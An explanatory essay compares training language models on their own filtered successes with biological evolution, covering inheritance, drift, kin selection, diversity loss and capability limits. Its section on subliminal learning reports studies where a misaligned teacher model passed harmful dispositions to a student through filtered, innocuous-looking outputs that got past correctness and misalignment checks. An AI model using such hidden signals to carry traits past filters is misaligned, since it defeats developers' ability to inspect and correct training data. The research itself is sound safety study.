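The breeding comparison is less accurate about inheritance. Ringer's dogs differ in their genes, while all the attempts in a round come from the same weights and differ because of random sampling. If a breeder picked the best sitters from 100 genetically identical dogs, their puppies would sit no better than the previous generation. The loop improves anyway because training changes the weights to make the lucky attempts more probable, as if somebody edited the genes of a dog that happened to sit so that its puppies would tend to sit. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which doesn't happen in breeding.

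Another objection is that gradient descent uses information that a breeder doesn't have. A breeder can succeed without knowing how a dog's brain produces sitting, but gradient descent calculates how every weight affects the output. On this view, training is more like recording a dog's brain while the dog sits and then altering the brain to make sitting more likely.

The gradient contains detailed information about how the model produces a text, but none about why the text passed. If the filter had kept answers at random, the program would have calculated each survivor's gradient in the same way. Information about passing enters only through the choice of survivors, as it does in breeding, and averaging their gradients gives the direction that raises log P(pass) fastest.

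Breeding has a similar property. Under standard assumptions, Lande's equation in quantitative genetics gives the change in a population's average traits as the gradient of log mean fitness, multiplied by a matrix that describes the heritable variation. The breeder doesn't calculate that gradient either. But selection in breeding can act only on genetic differences the herd already has, while a training step can change any weight that affects the probability of the surviving outputs.

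### Traits carried by unrelated text

If training on one text changes the answers to unrelated prompts, a surviving output might pass on traits that no reader could find in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this happens in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) and called it subliminal learning.

In their main experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every completion that wasn't a properly formatted number sequence. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction caused no comparable shift.

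A second experiment came closer to filtered self-training. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, a kind of training already known to make models give harmful answers to ordinary questions. This misaligned "teacher" then answered school mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer and removed any that another model flagged for signs of misalignment. The two checks eliminated 56% of the teacher's solutions.

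A student model, initially ordinary GPT-4.1, trained on the outputs that remained after filtering. It gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder. Students of well-behaved teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Checking the answers and reading the reasoning had not been enough to remove the trait.

The best evidence that the filters did not miss clues in the texts is that the effect depended on the student. Ordinary hints about owls should have worked on any capable model, but the number sequences reliably changed only students with the same base model as the teacher. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which affected each other and reportedly began from the same initial weights. Placing the examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning, had no effect.

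Identical starting weights are not necessary. In tests with small networks that classify handwritten digits, a student with different initial weights picked up some of the teacher's ability if it had first learned to imitate the teacher's initial outputs. The effect was weaker than with shared weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the role of the base model. It applies to a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss, such as a measure of how rarely it prefers owls. If the student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the same loss also falls for the student, unless the two updates are exactly perpendicular.

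The proof uses the same overlap of gradients as the rule above. The teacher's update changes its output on each input by an amount that depends on the gradient at that input. Training the student to match the new output moves its weights along the same gradient, in proportion to that change. In the simplest case, the dot product of the two updates is therefore the square of the change, which cannot be negative. If the starting weights differ, the gradients also differ and the proof fails.

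The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes a single training step in which the student imitates the teacher's full output probabilities. The experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text, so they fall well outside what the theorem covers.

Cloud and colleagues note that developers now commonly train models on their own successful attempts. This easily meets the condition of a shared base model, but the transfer also requires that the model generating the outputs differ from the model trained on them. When developers sample from the current weights and continue training those weights under the same prompts, the two models start out identical, and by the log-pass-rate identity the average update comes only from the filter.

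When training restarts from the original weights, as in STaR and Tencent's robot model, the model that learns from the texts differs from the further-trained model that wrote them. The two also differ if the sampling prompt contains an instruction that the training prompt leaves out, as in the owl experiment. These designs could transmit traits that have nothing to do with passing the filter, and the transfers might or might not add up over many rounds.

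### Replications and the dispute over low-rank training

Later studies have confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher was told to love Trump named him in about 78%. The effect reversed for elephants, dogs and tigers. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

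Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested five open models on mathematical reasoning after removing wrong answers, a set-up again close to the filtered loop. The probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Most of that came from Gemma-3-4B, which rose 13.3 points, while none of the others rose much more than 1. The preference sometimes spiked and then reversed during training, so testing only the finished model can miss it.

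The trait that a student gains most may also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how students' preferences changed for 30 traits at a time, such as 30 colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's log-probability of green by more than that of emerald. In 75.3% of their comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Related traits tended to rise together, as expected if their gradients overlap.

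The overlap rule suggests filtering out an unwanted trait by estimating how much each piece of training text contributes to it and removing the pieces that contribute most. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried this and found it unreliable. The methods usually identified the most influential tokens, most of which occurred where teachers with different preferences would have continued the text differently. But training on the tokens ranked least influential sometimes transmitted the trait as strongly as training on a random selection.

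A sharper dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that many of these experiments used. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns an addition to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. The width of those thin matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have, unlike in full fine-tuning.

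Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended heavily on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under its training system prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offered a possible explanation. The gradient on the teacher's text has a small but consistent component in the direction of the trait, and in these experiments this component grew only with adaptive optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

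Other results contradicted both claims. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) used teachers whose internal activity the experimenters had shifted directly, and found transfer under full fine-tuning and with a non-adaptive optimiser. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the log-probability of the trait rose by nearly the same amount at rank 256 as at rank 8 in students trained on number sequences, and fully fine-tuned students still generated more images of cats than the original model.

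*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) resolved much of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, students with the lowest ranks acquired the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect as adding new sequences.

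So low-rank training strengthens subliminal learning but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model, and that limits on training favour simple changes over memorising thousands of individual sequences. Subliminal learning should therefore concern developers who fine-tune all the weights on very large sets of surviving outputs, although nobody has shown that the same quantities apply to reasoning or to more complex traits.

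The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the student close to the original model reduces transfer. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on large weight changes often increased transfer. In a related experiment, where students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities also increased it. Yanagisawa and colleagues also penalised changes in output probabilities, most heavily early in training, but their penalty reduced transfer. The average gain in the mathematics experiment fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the student kept nearly all of its improvement in mathematics. The kind of penalty alone therefore cannot explain the disagreement. The two experiments with output penalties also used different training methods, models and data, and Feng and colleagues do not settle what determines whether a penalty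 strengthens or weakens transfer.

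## What follows from having no lineages

A lineage is a line of parents and offspring in which each member is a copy, with changes, of identifiable ancestors. Biologists use lineages to explain why relatives help each other, how families compete and how one species becomes two. Outputs in filtered self-training have no identifiable ancestors, because all the outputs that pass the filter in a round change the same weights. Some well-known results about evolution therefore don't hold for filtered self-training, and others hold for a different reason.

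### What could count as reproducing

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) gives three criteria for reproduction: a new individual appears, specific earlier individuals are the main cause of it, and it is of the same kind as they are. These criteria exclude the growth of an existing individual and the appearance of new individuals without definite parents.

Outputs fail the criterion about causes. The next round's answers to the clock problem are new texts of the same kind as the last round's, but no particular survivor is the main cause of any of them. If the developers removed one survivor from a training set of 100,000, the probabilities of later outputs would shift only slightly.

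A survivor can have descendants without passing on any material. A prion, for example, is a misfolded protein that bends normal proteins into its own shape. It contributes no matter to the new prions, but Godfrey-Smith still counts this as "formal" reproduction because each new prion got its shape from an earlier one. Similarly, if developers put a survivor into a prompt and ask the model to improve it, the revised text descends from the survivor. Some systems evolve computer programs in this way, but Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the language model in these systems supplies the mutations and does not itself reproduce.

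The weights do pass from round to round if developers continue training from the last round's weights. Richard Dawkins required a replicator to have longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Weights can last indefinitely and a computer can copy them exactly, but in an ordinary run each round's weights have only one successor, so there are no competing sets of weights to select between.

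The changes to the weights look more like growth than reproduction. In an aspen grove, hundreds of what look like separate trees may share one root system, and some biologists count the grove as a single individual and its new trunks as growth. A model's outputs are like the trunks because one persistent thing produces them all. When developers restart from the original model each round, as in STaR, the sets of weights don't even form a line of descent, because only the text that passed the filter connects one round's weights to the next.

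Developers can create a real population of models. If they train ten versions, keep the best two and train five new versions from each, each new model has a parent and eight of the original ten have no descendants. Hintze mentions recent projects that merge and mutate the weights of many models. Biological results about lineages could apply to those models, but not to the outputs of any one of them.

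A model's dispositions, such as a habit of writing out its working, seem most like genes. They affect whether outputs pass the filter, and they gain or lose influence as a result. The biologist George Williams defined an evolutionary gene as hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes by itself. This definition doesn't require DNA, so a stable habit might qualify.

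But it is hard to say where one disposition ends and another begins. Dawkins described a gene's rivals as its alleles, the alternative versions that could occupy the same position on a chromosome. A habit has no such position. The habit of writing out working includes the habit of doing so on clock problems, which includes the habit of converting times to minutes, and nothing in the network makes one of these the unit. Biological replicators have a milder form of this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whether an offspring is a copy of its parent depends on how finely one describes them. The example with three methods of arithmetic avoided the problem only because it defined the methods in advance.

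Training also strengthens or weakens a disposition in place rather than copying it. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, review proposals that a kind of evolution happens in brains within one lifetime, with patterns of neural activity as the units. They admit the mechanisms are hypothetical, but in the model they describe most concretely, successful patterns are copied from one group of simulated networks to the next.

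In David Hull's terms, outputs are good interactors, but nothing quite fills the role of replicator. It is still useful to track a habit's share of the outputs, as long as nobody infers that the habit has descendants. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Godfrey-Smith's book places Darwinian processes on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones. Filtered self-training belongs towards the marginal end, at least with respect to reproduction.

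### Adaptation without parents

Mathieu Charbonneau argued in *Populations without Reproduction* (2014) that Darwinian evolution doesn't need lineages. It needs new members of a population to replace old ones, which he calls generation, and changes in the mix of types to carry over to the new members, which he calls memory. Parents producing offspring is one way to get both.

His thought experiment closely resembles the filtered loop. A researcher synthesises a population of bacteria that cannot reproduce and adds a poison. Some types survive better than others. The researcher counts the survivors of each type, enters the proportions in a spreadsheet, synthesises a new population in those proportions and poisons it again. After enough repetitions the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium had a parent. With perfect refitting, a language model's weights carry the proportions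 from one round to the next, as the spreadsheet does here.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reject the example. They say the later bacteria did not evolve from the earlier ones, because synthesis cuts the biological link between generations. They also say the bacteria have no capacity of their own to build complex adaptations, because the researcher does all the work. They compare crediting the bacteria with this capacity to calling somebody a good swimmer when people underwater are moving her arms and legs.

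The comparison is fair for deciding what to credit the bacteria with. But someone who wants to know what a training loop will produce can include the researcher, or the training program, in the system. Zhang and Li also limit their conclusion to biology. Their doubt about complex adaptations is still serious, because a spreadsheet that only records the proportions of existing types can never produce a new type.

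Computer scientists have built many systems that remove this limitation. An estimation-of-distribution algorithm searches for good solutions by sampling candidates from a probability model, scoring them, and refitting the model to the best. Krejca and Witt (2018) note in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* that every such algorithm that theorists had analysed discards its candidates after each round. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms keep candidates and modify them, so they do have lineages.

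The simplest version, the univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA), works on strings of ones and zeros and stores one number per position, the probability of a one. Suppose the strings have four positions, the score is the number of ones, and each probability starts at one half. The algorithm samples some strings and keeps the best three, 1101, 1110 and 0111. It then sets each probability to the share of ones at that position among the survivors, which gives 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 2/3. The chance of sampling the perfect string 1111 rises from 6% to 30%, although 1111 was not among the survivors. If 1111 appears in the next round, it will have no parent, because it will have been sampled from probabilities that combine all three survivors.

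This answers part of Zhang and Li's doubt. A refitted model can produce combinations that no survivor contained, and it can improve on them round after round. Krejca and Witt write that engineers have used these algorithms very successfully on practical problems. That success doesn't settle whether a loop of this kind could ever build something as intricate as an eye.

A related algorithm, population-based incremental learning, moves only part of the way towards the survivors. With a learning rate ρ between 0 and 1, it sets

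new probability = (1 − ρ) · old probability + ρ · share among survivors

UMDA is the special case in which ρ is 1. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* (Doerr and Zheng, 2019) explains that the basic cross-entropy method for discrete problems uses the same formula but can change ρ over time.

Filtered self-training belongs to this family but uses a much richer model. Fine-tuning, like refitting in the cross-entropy method, aims to make the survivors as probable as possible. UMDA treats each position as independent of the others, while a language model makes each word depend on all the words before it and uses the same weights for every prompt. The proofs about simple algorithms therefore show what can happen without lineages, but not how fast it will happen in a language model.

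### Losing diversity by chance

In a small population, a gene that makes no difference to survival can still become universal or disappear. Some individuals happen to leave more offspring, so the gene's frequency changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays unless a mutation occurs. Biologists call these random changes genetic drift, and they use the term fixation for when the frequency reaches 100%. They often explain fixation through family lines, with all the present copies descending from a single past copy.

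Estimation-of-distribution algorithms also drift, even though they have no lineages. If the strings above had a fifth position that did not affect the score, the three survivors would agree on it by chance in a quarter of cases. If all three had a zero there, UMDA would set the probability of a one to 0 and could never sample a one at that position again.

With μ survivors, a neutral position whose current probability is p has on average the same probability after a round. The actual value varies around p, with variance

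ρ² · p(1 − p) / μ

The variance is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so p can stop drifting only at those values. Doerr and Zheng proved that for UMDA the expected number of rounds before p reaches one of them is proportional to μ. By the usual approximation in population genetics, this number is about 1.4μ when p starts at one half, or roughly 140 rounds with 100 survivors. With partial updates, the time before the algorithm keeps sampling the same value is proportional to μ/ρ², so lowering the learning rate ρ from 1 to 0.1 makes it about a hundred times as long.

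Drift can also make the algorithm settle on the worse value at a position. If that position affects the score only slightly, luck in the other positions may determine which strings survive. Krejca and Witt describe a standard precaution, which is to keep every probability slightly away from 0 and 1, commonly between 1/n and 1 − 1/n for strings of length n. *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (2024) considers a riskier approach, in which the algorithm gains speed by allowing drift and corrects the resulting errors later.

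Drift is unlikely to eliminate a habit that affects a language model's answers to all prompts. With 100,000 survivors per round, the same approximation gives about 140,000 rounds before one variant is lost, and real runs last only a few rounds. Drift matters more for a habit confined to one prompt. Suppose the model has two equally common and equally good ways of answering a prompt. If the filter keeps four answers, all four will use the same way in one case out of eight. If it keeps only the best answer, one way disappears from that prompt's training data every time.

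A lookup table that fitted those data perfectly would lose the other way of answering after one round. A network may keep it, because training on survivors from similar prompts changes many of the same weights, and some of those survivors probably use the other way. The network also never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, which has the same effect as the precaution above. But a developer who samples eight attempts will almost never see an answer with a probability of one in a million.

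The frequencies of traits in a model's outputs behave much as they do in biology, but the outputs have no genealogy. A geneticist can compare DNA from living people and estimate when their common ancestor lived. A model's outputs, however, can all share a turn of phrase without having got it from any single earlier output.

### Why copies of a model are not kin

Worker ants raise their sisters and have few or no offspring of their own. The usual explanation is kin selection, which William Hamilton summarised in a rule. A gene for helping spreads when

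r · b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is the relatedness between the two, which is normally one half for full siblings. A gene that makes an animal give up one offspring so that its full sister can have three more will therefore spread, since half of three is more than one.

Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient of help is to carry the helper's gene than a random member of the population is. Two independently sampled outputs are no more alike than any other pair from that model and prompt, so r is 0. The fact that all of a model's outputs come from the same weights therefore doesn't make r equal to 1, or imply that copies of the model should help each other as cells in a body do.

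Suppose developers sample attempts in pairs, and each attempt can leave notes for its partner. An attempt normally passes 50% of the time. Writing notes lowers an attempt's own chance of passing by 10 percentage points and raises its partner's by 30. The model writes notes in 30% of its attempts. By Hamilton's rule, note-writing spreads only if the relatedness between partners, r, is more than a third.

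When attempts are sampled independently, those that write notes are as likely as the others to have a partner that writes notes. Attempts with notes therefore pass 49% of the time and the others 59%. With perfect refitting, the share of attempts that write notes falls from 30% to 26%. It keeps falling in later rounds, even though a model that always wrote notes would pass 70% of the time and a model that never wrote them would pass only 50%.

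Now suppose that both attempts in a pair continue the same opening paragraph, which already determines whether they write notes. Every note-writer then has a note-writing partner, so r is 1. Note-writers pass 70% of the time and the others 50%, so the share of note-writers rises to 37.5%. The rule requires helpers to meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. In animals this usually happens because they share a family, but the rule does not require a family tree.

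Developers can also select for helping directly, by keeping or discarding both partners' texts together. The helper's text then enters the training data whenever the pair succeeds, so helping benefits the helper and kin selection is unnecessary. Anyone who expects copies of a model to cooperate because they are "related" should look at how the developers sampled and filtered their texts.

### Rival families, selfish genes and species

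Families in a population compete for limited places, and their success is measured by their descendants. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that this reproductive competition is a core feature of the clearest cases of natural selection. In the loop, outputs compete for places among the survivors when the filter keeps the best of n. The competition is much weaker after that, because training on a survivor can also raise the probability of an output it beat if their gradients overlap, as if a stag's breeding also gave his defeated rival more calves.

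Selfish genetic elements are parts of a genome that spread without helping the organism. Normally each of an animal's two copies of a chromosome has an even chance of getting into an egg or sperm cell. The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) describes chromosomes that raise their own rate of reproduction by biasing these odds in their favor. Transposons instead insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Both depend on parts of the genome being copied or passed on separately from the rest. This can't happen to part of a neural network, because the whole set of weights is passed on together.

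Under ordinary imitation, a phrase doesn't spread like a transposon just by occurring many times in each output. The updates that make the phrase more likely and those that make it less likely cancel on average, unless outputs that repeat it pass the filter more often.

Some ways of training do upset this balance. Suppose the training program divides each survivor's gradient by the survivor's length L, so that long texts don't dominate. If the filter keeps everything, the average push is then

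Σ π(y) · (1/L(y)) · ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y)/L(y)

The right-hand side is the direction that raises the average of 1/L fastest, so the model tends to write shorter outputs even though the filter ignores length. Short outputs resemble a cheating chromosome in that they gain their advantage at the copying stage rather than by passing the filter. But this advantage comes only from a bias in how the program weights the texts, and there is still no separate element with descendants of its own.

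Speciation needs lineages more clearly than any of these results does, because one population has to split into two that stop exchanging genes. A single model can learn to answer legal questions and cooking questions in different styles, but both styles depend on the same weights. This is more like an ant colony, where the same genes produce workers and soldiers. A model splits into two branches only when developers copy its weights and train the copies separately. Even that split need not be permanent, because developers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights.

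Some search algorithms reproduce one useful effect of speciation. Hamidi and Deacon describe quality-diversity algorithms, which divide candidates into niches and compare them only within a niche, so an unusual candidate doesn't have to beat the best ordinary ones. Keeping a fixed number of survivors per prompt protects hard prompts in a similar way. But the survivors from every prompt then train one shared model, whereas a quality-diversity algorithm stores the winners separately.

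### Language models that do have offspring

Hintze built language models that reproduce, unlike those in filtered self-training. Each model has a genome, a string of text that is also a computer program. A controlled environment runs the program, which trains a new model to recite the string. The environment then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and samples its answer, which becomes the next generation's genome. Any mistake in the recitation is a mutation.

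Like filtered self-training, Hintze's experiment alternates between sampling text and training on it. But each new model learns from one text, so that text is its identifiable parent. The original genome had 1,791 characters, and about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest had fatal errors in their code. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, one model wrote "evs." for "ever" in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. In filtered self-training, an error like this in one sample that passed the filter would be a single example among thousands.

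Selection worked on these models much as it does on organisms. Hintze started a population of 100 with a genome that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations the figure was 92%. Two mutations, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate, accounted for the improvement. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both from the same ancestors. The outputs of a filtered loop have no lineages, so their traits can't be traced to shared ancestors in this way.

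In an earlier attempt, Hintze chose parents by how little they trained. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, and the population died out in the next generation because the mutant's offspring could not reproduce.

Using the weights as the genome worked badly. Each model wrote a program that copied its own weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and scored the models on a simple game of catching falling blocks. The working models improved from 50% to only about 57–60%, whereas a lineage with a text genome had learned to play perfectly in 107 steps. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve others stopped evolving because two stray characters had turned the instruction to mutate into a comment. This error gave models an advantage, since none of their offspring carried a fatal mutation.

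Larger models are harder to reproduce. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, train a child from random weights on text it had written. After two billion tokens, the child could output the genome well enough that most of its own offspring would run, but on standard benchmarks it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing.

Hintze did not test an arrangement in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts, which each model also inherits and varies. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Filtered self-training already passes on acquired characteristics. To give it lineages as well, developers would have to make several copies each round, train each on its own texts, and let the copies compete to be the source of the next round's copies.

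## New variation and what builds up over rounds

In Hintze's self-copying models, new variants came from copying errors. Organisms get theirs similarly, through mutation and, in sexual species, through recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes. Filtered self-training copies nothing, and its filter can only remove outputs, so anything new must come from sampling or from the way training changes the weights.

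### What sampling can supply

The eight attempts at the clock problem all came from the same weights, so an unusual attempt is a low-probability output of the same model, not a mutant. A mutation is in the genome as soon as it happens, whether it helps or harms, but an unusual attempt affects the next round only if the filter keeps it and the developers train on it.

An output that nobody samples cannot be kept. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

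1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of passing the filter, the chance that at least one passes is 0.8% with eight attempts, 6% with 64 and 63% with a thousand. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. Researchers average this chance over a set of problems and call the result pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

A large set of problems partly makes up for this. With 10,000 problems at p = 0.001 and eight attempts at each, about 80 problems will have a survivor. Rare useful mutations are likewise more likely to appear in large populations of organisms. Because all prompts share the same weights, training on the survivors may also help with the remaining problems. If it raises their p to 0.01, the chance of a survivor in eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 7.7%.

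More sampling helps less than the formula implies when a developer wants a new approach, because repeated attempts at one prompt are often variations on the same idea. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 1,833 programming problems that it rarely or never solved. With four ordinary attempts at each problem, the model solved 42. When the researchers instead had it draw up a tree of possible approaches, pick four different paths through the tree and write one solution for each, it solved 155.

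The difference also appeared after training. On hard problems from two other benchmarks, the original model's pass@64 was 5.2%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from four ordinary attempts per problem left it unchanged, and using 64 attempts raised it only to 6.5%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from the tree method raised it to 15.5%, and using those from a simpler method that prompts for a list of approaches raised it to 17.5%.

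Gurung and colleagues also reversed the filter, discarding every correct solution and training on the varied failures. The two methods still reached 12.8% and 14.8%, so selecting for correctness added only 2.7 points in each case. This is probably because the model wrote the solutions under instructions that named an approach, and the training prompts left those instructions out. Training therefore changed how the model responds to a problem without the instructions, even when the filter kept only wrong solutions.

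Randomly disturbing the model is a closer analogue of mutation. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) injected random embeddings, vectors like those that normally represent words, during sampling. This produced correct solutions to more of the hard problems, and a model fine-tuned on them scored 1.66 points higher than one fine-tuned on ordinary correct samples. Unlike a mutation, the noise is not inherited. The next model learns only from the resulting texts, and it was evaluated without noise.

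### New combinations of old skills

Language models can combine skills much as the bit-string algorithm combined digits, so shared weights are a rough substitute for recombination. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that a task may be within a model's reach even if the model never produces a complete solution, provided it already has the component skills.

How readily models combine skills is less clear. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then applied reinforcement learning. Practice on simple chains of functions taught the model to solve longer chains than it had trained on, but practice on single functions did not teach it to chain them. The chaining skill also transferred to a different task, as long as the model had already learned that task's basic operations.

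*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition in problems that chain arithmetic steps. If the model had seen two-part examples before reinforcement learning, it learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples it did not improve, even though it had all the separate skills and practised on the longer problems. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because models vary in how often they chain steps correctly by luck at the start, and training can reinforce only the correct attempts they produce.

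Models can also take combinations apart. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model was trained only on chains of three functions but could then apply each function on its own. Reinforcement learning helped much more with combinations absent from the training data than with familiar ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models solved games with more numbers than they had practised on, using new arrangements of operations.

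Training helps less with problems that need a new strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on one family of mathematics problems and tested them on related problems where the familiar method doesn't work. Accuracy on the practised family rose, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points, but accuracy on the related problems stayed near zero in most settings. Training also didn't help with some problems that combined topics, such as greatest common divisors and polynomial roots.

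All these experiments on combining skills used reinforcement learning. Imitating survivors moves the weights in a similar direction at first, so the results probably apply to filtered self-training too, but nobody has shown that they apply fully.

### How repeated filtering narrows the range

Repeated rounds also tend to reduce the variety of a model's correct answers. The formula for survivors does not predict this, because perfect refitting preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two passing outputs. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same proportional rule for an idealised form of reinforcement learning and describes it as a bias towards answers that were already common. This is correct in the sense that common correct answers gain more probability in absolute terms, but they do not become more common relative to rarer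 correct answers.

In actual training, a gradient step can increase the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers. Suppose a lookup table gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, another 10%, and failing answers 60%. After filtering, the two correct answers make up 75% and 25% of the surviving samples. A gradient step raises each answer's score by the learning rate times the gap between its share of the survivors and its current probability. The gap is 0.45 for the more common answer and 0.15 for the rarer one. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises their probabilities to about 51% and 13%, which increases the ratio from three to one to about four to one.

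If the developers keep training on the same survivors until the table fits them, the ratio returns to three to one. If they instead draw new survivors after every step, the common answer's advantage compounds, although the effect weakens as failures become rare.

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) use a version of the replicator equation to predict a more drastic "winner-takes-all" collapse for STaR, in which any early lead grows until a single correct solution remains. For GRPO, they predict that the ratios between correct solutions change only by chance. In their equation for STaR, the leading solution keeps gaining even when every output passes. That looks too strong for a model that trains on fair samples from its current weights, because the average update is zero when every output passes.

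Sampling is often not fair in this sense. Many developers use a low temperature, which makes likely words even more likely and removes rare outputs before filtering. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how each successive model then learns from a narrower range of text. Small samples also lose rare outputs by chance, which adds to the effect.

Filtered self-training may still preserve more variety than reinforcement learning. In work on shortening proofs, Gu and colleagues found that filtered training did better than reinforcement learning when the model had 32 attempts at each proof, but worse when it had one.

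A method that no longer appears in a model's outputs may remain in its weights. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to 1,530 valid arithmetic solutions early and late in reinforcement learning. The probability fell most at the first number of the solution, which determines what kind of solution follows. The model could still carry out the later arithmetic. When the experimenters inserted a short opening of this kind into the model's own failed attempts, it reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time. A suitable prompt may therefore be enough to recover a neglected method, whereas a gene variant that nobody in a population carries is gone until a new mutation or a migrant brings it back.

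### Going beyond the original model

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own successes can teach it to do things it couldn't already do. They usually test this by giving the original and the trained model many attempts at each question. If training has only made existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared trained models with their originals in six cases, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models still solved roughly 93 to 99% of the questions their originals could solve, but they lost more questions than they gained. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for the original. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the original 40%.

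Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same with five other models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They trace this to prompts on which every attempt fails. In GRPO, each attempt's score then equals the group average, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update, just as a prompt with no surviving attempts adds nothing in filtered self-training.

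To remedy this, they brought in solutions from elsewhere. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems, ten that it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models. This resembles gene flow, in which migrants bring variants that the local population lacks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise concludes that without outside exploration, training mostly reweights what the model already samples.

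Yuan and colleagues object that this pattern holds only on tasks where the original model already does well given many attempts. Such tasks leave little to discover. The measure also counts lucky guesses as successes. The answer to a leg-counting puzzle is a small whole number, so a model given 1,024 attempts will sometimes be right by luck. The original model's guesses are more varied, which makes a lucky answer more likely. Part of its lead may therefore come from guessing rather than from reasoning ability lost in training.

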